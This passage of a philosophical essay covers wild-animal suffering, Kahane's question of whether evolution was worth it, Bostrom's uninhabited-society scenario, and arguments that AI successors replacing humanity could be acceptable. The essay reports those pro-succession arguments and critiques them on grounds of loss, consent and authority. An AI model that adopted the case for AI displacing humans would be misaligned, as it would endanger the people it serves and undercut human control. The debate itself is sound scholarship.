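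The cod calculation leaves out enjoyment. Suppose that the fish breed once a year and that the adults also have a one in ten chance of being sentient, or able to feel. About 45 minutes a day of enjoyment for each adult, as intense as the suffering, would balance the corrected figure. If the young suffered for 100 seconds instead of ten, each adult would need about seven and a half hours a day. The example shows that the amount of suffering could be enormous, but not that it exceeds the enjoyment. Horta accepts that many small animals may not be sentient and that very short lives contain little suffering each, but he thinks the number of early deaths outweighs both points.

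Ng also offered a mathematical proof. Suppose that *n* animals fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds. Success brings enjoyment and failure brings suffering, and the body pays a cost, such as energy, to produce either feeling. Let *f* be the amount of feeling that a given cost produces. It has diminishing returns, so each extra unit of cost adds less feeling than the last. If the cost is *x* for a success and *y* for a failure, selection should favour the largest possible gap between how the two feel for a given total cost. The best balance is where

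*n* *f*′(*x*) = *f*′(*y*)

with *f*′ standing for the extra feeling from one more unit of cost. When failure is common, intense suffering is expensive because so many animals need it, so selection makes each case milder. Ng thought that total suffering, *n* *f*(*y*), would still exceed total enjoyment, *f*(*x*).

That last step was wrong, as Ng himself acknowledged in a paper with Zach Groff. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, substitute the value of *n* from the equation above. Total suffering is then greater only if

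*f*(*y*) *f*′(*y*) > *f*(*x*) *f*′(*x*)

Each side is half the slope of *f*². Since *y* is smaller than *x*, the inequality holds if *f*² also has diminishing returns, but diminishing returns in *f* alone do not guarantee it.

A simple family of curves shows how much this matters. If *f*(*x*) = *x*^*a*, the ratio of total suffering to total enjoyment is *n*^((1 − 2*a*)/(1 − *a*)). These are the results when 100 animals fail for each one that succeeds:

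| Value of *a* | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10 times as much suffering as enjoyment |
| 1/2 | Equal amounts |
| 3/4 | 10,000 times as much enjoyment as suffering |

All three curves have diminishing returns, and nobody has measured which is closest to the truth. Groff and Ng conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect either suffering or enjoyment to predominate. Groff (2019), in *How much do wild animals suffer*, adds that many writers support the pessimistic view with several sources, all of which go back to Ng's 1995 paper. The view therefore seemed to have more independent support than it did.

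Some readers took the correction as good news because they thought evolution should make very common kinds of suffering mild. In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Gloor (2026) says this may be true of adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and gain little from protecting their limbs. Most sea turtle hatchlings also die soon, but the survivors need their limbs for decades, so selection should not dull their pain early in life. Hunger can't fade with repetition either, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Gloor also points out that an animal in chronic pain can often still reproduce, whereas one in permanent bliss would probably neglect to eat or flee. He recommends studying the lives of actual animals instead of relying on either model.

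*Positive wild animal welfare* (Browning and Veit, 2023) argues that until there are better ways to measure welfare, the debate about wild animal welfare rests on intuitions that can support either side. Scholars also disagree about what to measure. *Suffering and Meaning in the Lives of Wild Animals* (Gardner, 2022) argues that wild animals' lives can have meaning, which can offset some of their suffering.

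If Horta is right, the recovery after the asteroid may have been the worst part, since it filled the world with more short and painful lives, but if he is wrong it may have been a great good. Knowing whether he is right still wouldn't be enough to judge the asteroid, because a world that kept its dinosaurs would also have been full of wild animals.

### Was evolution worth it?

In an article published online in *Philosophical Studies* in 2022, Kahane considers the whole evolutionary history behind human existence, which he estimates involved the suffering of quadrillions of sentient beings. He distinguishes two meanings of "worth it". Derek Parfit took it to mean that the good outweighs the bad. Bernard Williams, writing about Nietzsche, was concerned with whether the good could have come about without the bad. Kahane thinks a history was worth it only if the good outweighs the bad and could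 not have come about without it.

Drawing on Ng and Horta, he first finds a strong but inconclusive case that evolution before humans was bad overall. He relies on the number of early deaths rather than Ng's mathematics, so Groff and Ng's correction doesn't directly refute him. But it weakens his confidence that the case would be "nearly conclusive" if fish can feel.

If Kahane is right, the world had contained far more bad than good by the time humans arrived. He doubts that people have made up for this, even on the generous assumption that human lives have been good on the whole. If only pleasure and pain count, there have been far too few humans to outweigh the earlier suffering. Knowledge, art and friendship may be worth much more than simple pleasures, but he finds it implausible that the first handprint on a cave wall cancelled out hundreds of millions of years of agony.

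Parfit thought a hundred very good lives would be enough to outweigh one slightly worse than nothing. By that ratio, outweighing one quadrillion bad animal lives would require 100 quadrillion very good ones, which is more than 800,000 times the number of humans ever born. Kahane leaves open whether the future could contain enough good to outweigh the bad, since humans or their descendants might flourish for millions of years and treat animals much better.

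Kahane next asks whether evolution could realistically have gone better. It could not have gone much better for the animals that actually lived, because when a gazelle escapes, a lion goes hungry, and any large change would soon have led to different animals being born. If it doesn't matter which animals exist, a better history is easier to imagine, with fewer mass extinctions or a kinder and cleverer species in place of ours. But he thinks every realistic path to sentient life involves vast suffering, because competition and early death are part of how evolution works.

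The only way to avoid that suffering was for sentient life never to evolve, and Kahane holds that nothing would then have had any value. He provisionally rejects this option as long as there is a decent chance that the good will eventually outweigh the bad. He concludes that people can see the suffering as a "necessary evil" and accept it soberly, but not celebrate it. An impartial judge would probably still wish that some better species had evolved in place of humans. But Kahane thinks people may prefer the history that led to them, because they owe nothing to beings who never existed.

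He admits he is uncomfortable with this and asks whether we would accept a thousand-year Reich that murdered billions of people if it were necessary for a glorious future. He suggests that evolution may be easier to accept because most of its suffering took place in very short lives, but says he still struggles with the question.

Kahane says his conclusion would not make it permissible to bring about such a history on purpose. His defence also works only if nothing good could have come about another way. People deciding about AI have alternatives, such as building it more slowly, keeping it under human control or not building some kinds at all. An optimist who calls the loss of the incumbents a necessary evil would have to show that none of these alternatives could lead to a comparable good.

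### Two points of view of the universe

Defenders of the cosmic version of the argument may reply that all this focuses too much on particular creatures. In Patel's interview, Richard Sutton suggested setting aside our human perspective and taking "the point of view of the universe", from which designed intelligence is a major new stage.

The phrase "the point of view of the universe" is best known from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who used it in a very different sense, to describe how a person would judge without favouring anyone. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he wrote that from this point of view, one individual's good matters no more than another's, unless there is reason to think that more good can be achieved in one case.

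From Sidgwick's point of view, an AI's welfare counts if it has any, and so does the welfare of every person its arrival might make worse off. Sutton's list of stages classifies what exists without reference to anyone's welfare. A new stage can therefore be important without being good, just as an astronomer could call the death of the Sun a major stage.

Sidgwick could accept one of Sutton's points, a warning against feeling entitled to a good position because "we are here first". Being first is a poor reason for counting more than others, but so is coming later or being more intelligent. Patel raised a related problem by pointing out that Nazis were human. People would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, so a successor's kinship with us is not enough to make a succession good.

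### A complex world with nobody in it

Some people value complexity or intelligence in itself, whether or not anyone benefits. Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario tests this view. It begins with technology that can copy human minds into computers. Engineers then learn to split a mind into modules, such as those for arithmetic, language or decision-making, and to connect modules from different minds.

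Competition then pushes digital people to replace their own abilities with rented ones. Someone who needs arithmetic only for doing the accounts can rent a better arithmetic module from a company. They can do the same with language, and eventually with decisions about how to live. A few people keep doing everything themselves, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. Modules that work well together may no longer add up to anything like a human mind. The economy might end up richer and more intricate than any before it but contain no conscious beings.

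Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society. He objects to it because the machines feel nothing, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. He compares them to corporations and states, which are highly complex but which people usually value only for what they do for human beings. He doesn't object to machines replacing people as such, because he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

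Consciousness might prove useful, in which case competition would preserve it. Bostrom considers the hope that play and art would survive as displays of ability, like a peacock's tail, but he notes that an auditor could check those abilities more efficiently. He also describes a world in which workers stay conscious but do nothing but drudgery, so preserving consciousness wouldn't be enough to make the outcome good.

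Someone could accept all this and still think the empty world has value because it is intricate. No experiment could prove them wrong, but they would have to argue for that value separately, since a record of rising complexity shows only that complexity rose. The more common view is that complexity matters because it makes richer lives possible. On that view, whether a complex world is good depends on what those lives are like, and complex nervous systems also make new kinds of suffering possible.

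### The case for successors

Suppose instead that AI successors were conscious and flourished. Some utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total welfare of everyone affected, argue that replacing humans with them need not be a moral catastrophe. An asteroid that killed all complex life would end everything of value on Earth, they say, but civilisation could continue under AI systems and might contain at least as much welfare as before. In their view, preferring humans just for being human would be speciesism, a bias towards one's own species that critics compare to racism.

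These utilitarians add that everyone now alive will be replaced anyway, by later generations whose values may seem strange to us. They also doubt that people care most about the species. Most people would probably choose a century of utopia followed by a peaceful end to humanity over two years of misery after which different humans carry on.

Some of the replies don't rely on species membership. Some critics say that the claim that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one is strong, and that its defenders need to provide evidence. The defenders answer that such a civilisation could be much better as well as worse. Other critics expect AI systems to care about different things from people, whereas parents and children share genes and much of their culture. The defenders respond that AI systems learn from human writing, and that "human values" may be no more privileged than "North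 American values". Neither side has good evidence about what goals advanced AI systems will have.

The comparison with generations has a clearer weakness. Children don't normally kill their parents, and most people grow old having helped to raise those who replace them. A violent replacement would be wrong even if the killers were humans who went on to live happier lives than their victims, so people can object to it without being speciesist. Williams defended loyalty to humanity even against superior beings. Critics of speciesism would reject that view, but the case against killing the existing population doesn't depend on it.

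Defenders of successors generally agree that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. Some argue that those people still have reason to want AI soon, because it could cure diseases and slow ageing. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve that. If about 68 million people die each year and AI would have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or about 8% of the population. In return, it would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Counting only people alive now, a pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasted.

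This calculation favours speed by assuming that AI would prevent every death from the first day. Some critics also expect a pause to reduce the risk by more than one percentage point a year, which would reverse the result. But the calculation treats the welfare of living people as a reason in its own right, which an appeal to successors alone does not.

### Welfare, loss and authority

The case for successors combines three separate questions: whether they would have welfare, whether their good could outweigh what the incumbents lose, and who may decide.

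Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system has welfare. Functionalists think a mind depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of, so they see no barrier in principle to conscious machines. Others think consciousness requires a living body. An AI system's reports of its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to talk from people who have feelings. On some theories, having preferences is enough for welfare, and AI agents that pursue goals seem stronger candidates than a thermostat. But it is unclear which preferences matter morally. Evolutionary history is little help here, because every being we know to be conscious is an animal.

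There could be an enormous number of successors. If they had welfare, someone who simply adds up welfare could conclude that enough good lives would outweigh the loss of eight billion people. Others think that creating a happy being doesn't compensate a person who dies to make room for it, because the being would have missed nothing by never existing. Even if the successors' good were greater than the incumbents' loss, the loss would fail Kahane's second test if the successors could have had comparably good lives alongside humans.

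Favourable answers about welfare and loss would still not give anyone the right to decide for everyone else. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Some utilitarians reject such limits, and they can add that a pause also harms people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a cure. This is a good argument for giving those patients a say, but it doesn't entitle a company to decide for them. Sutton's wish for change to be voluntary is hard to reconcile with his belief that succession is inevitable, because people can't volunteer for something they have no power to refuse.
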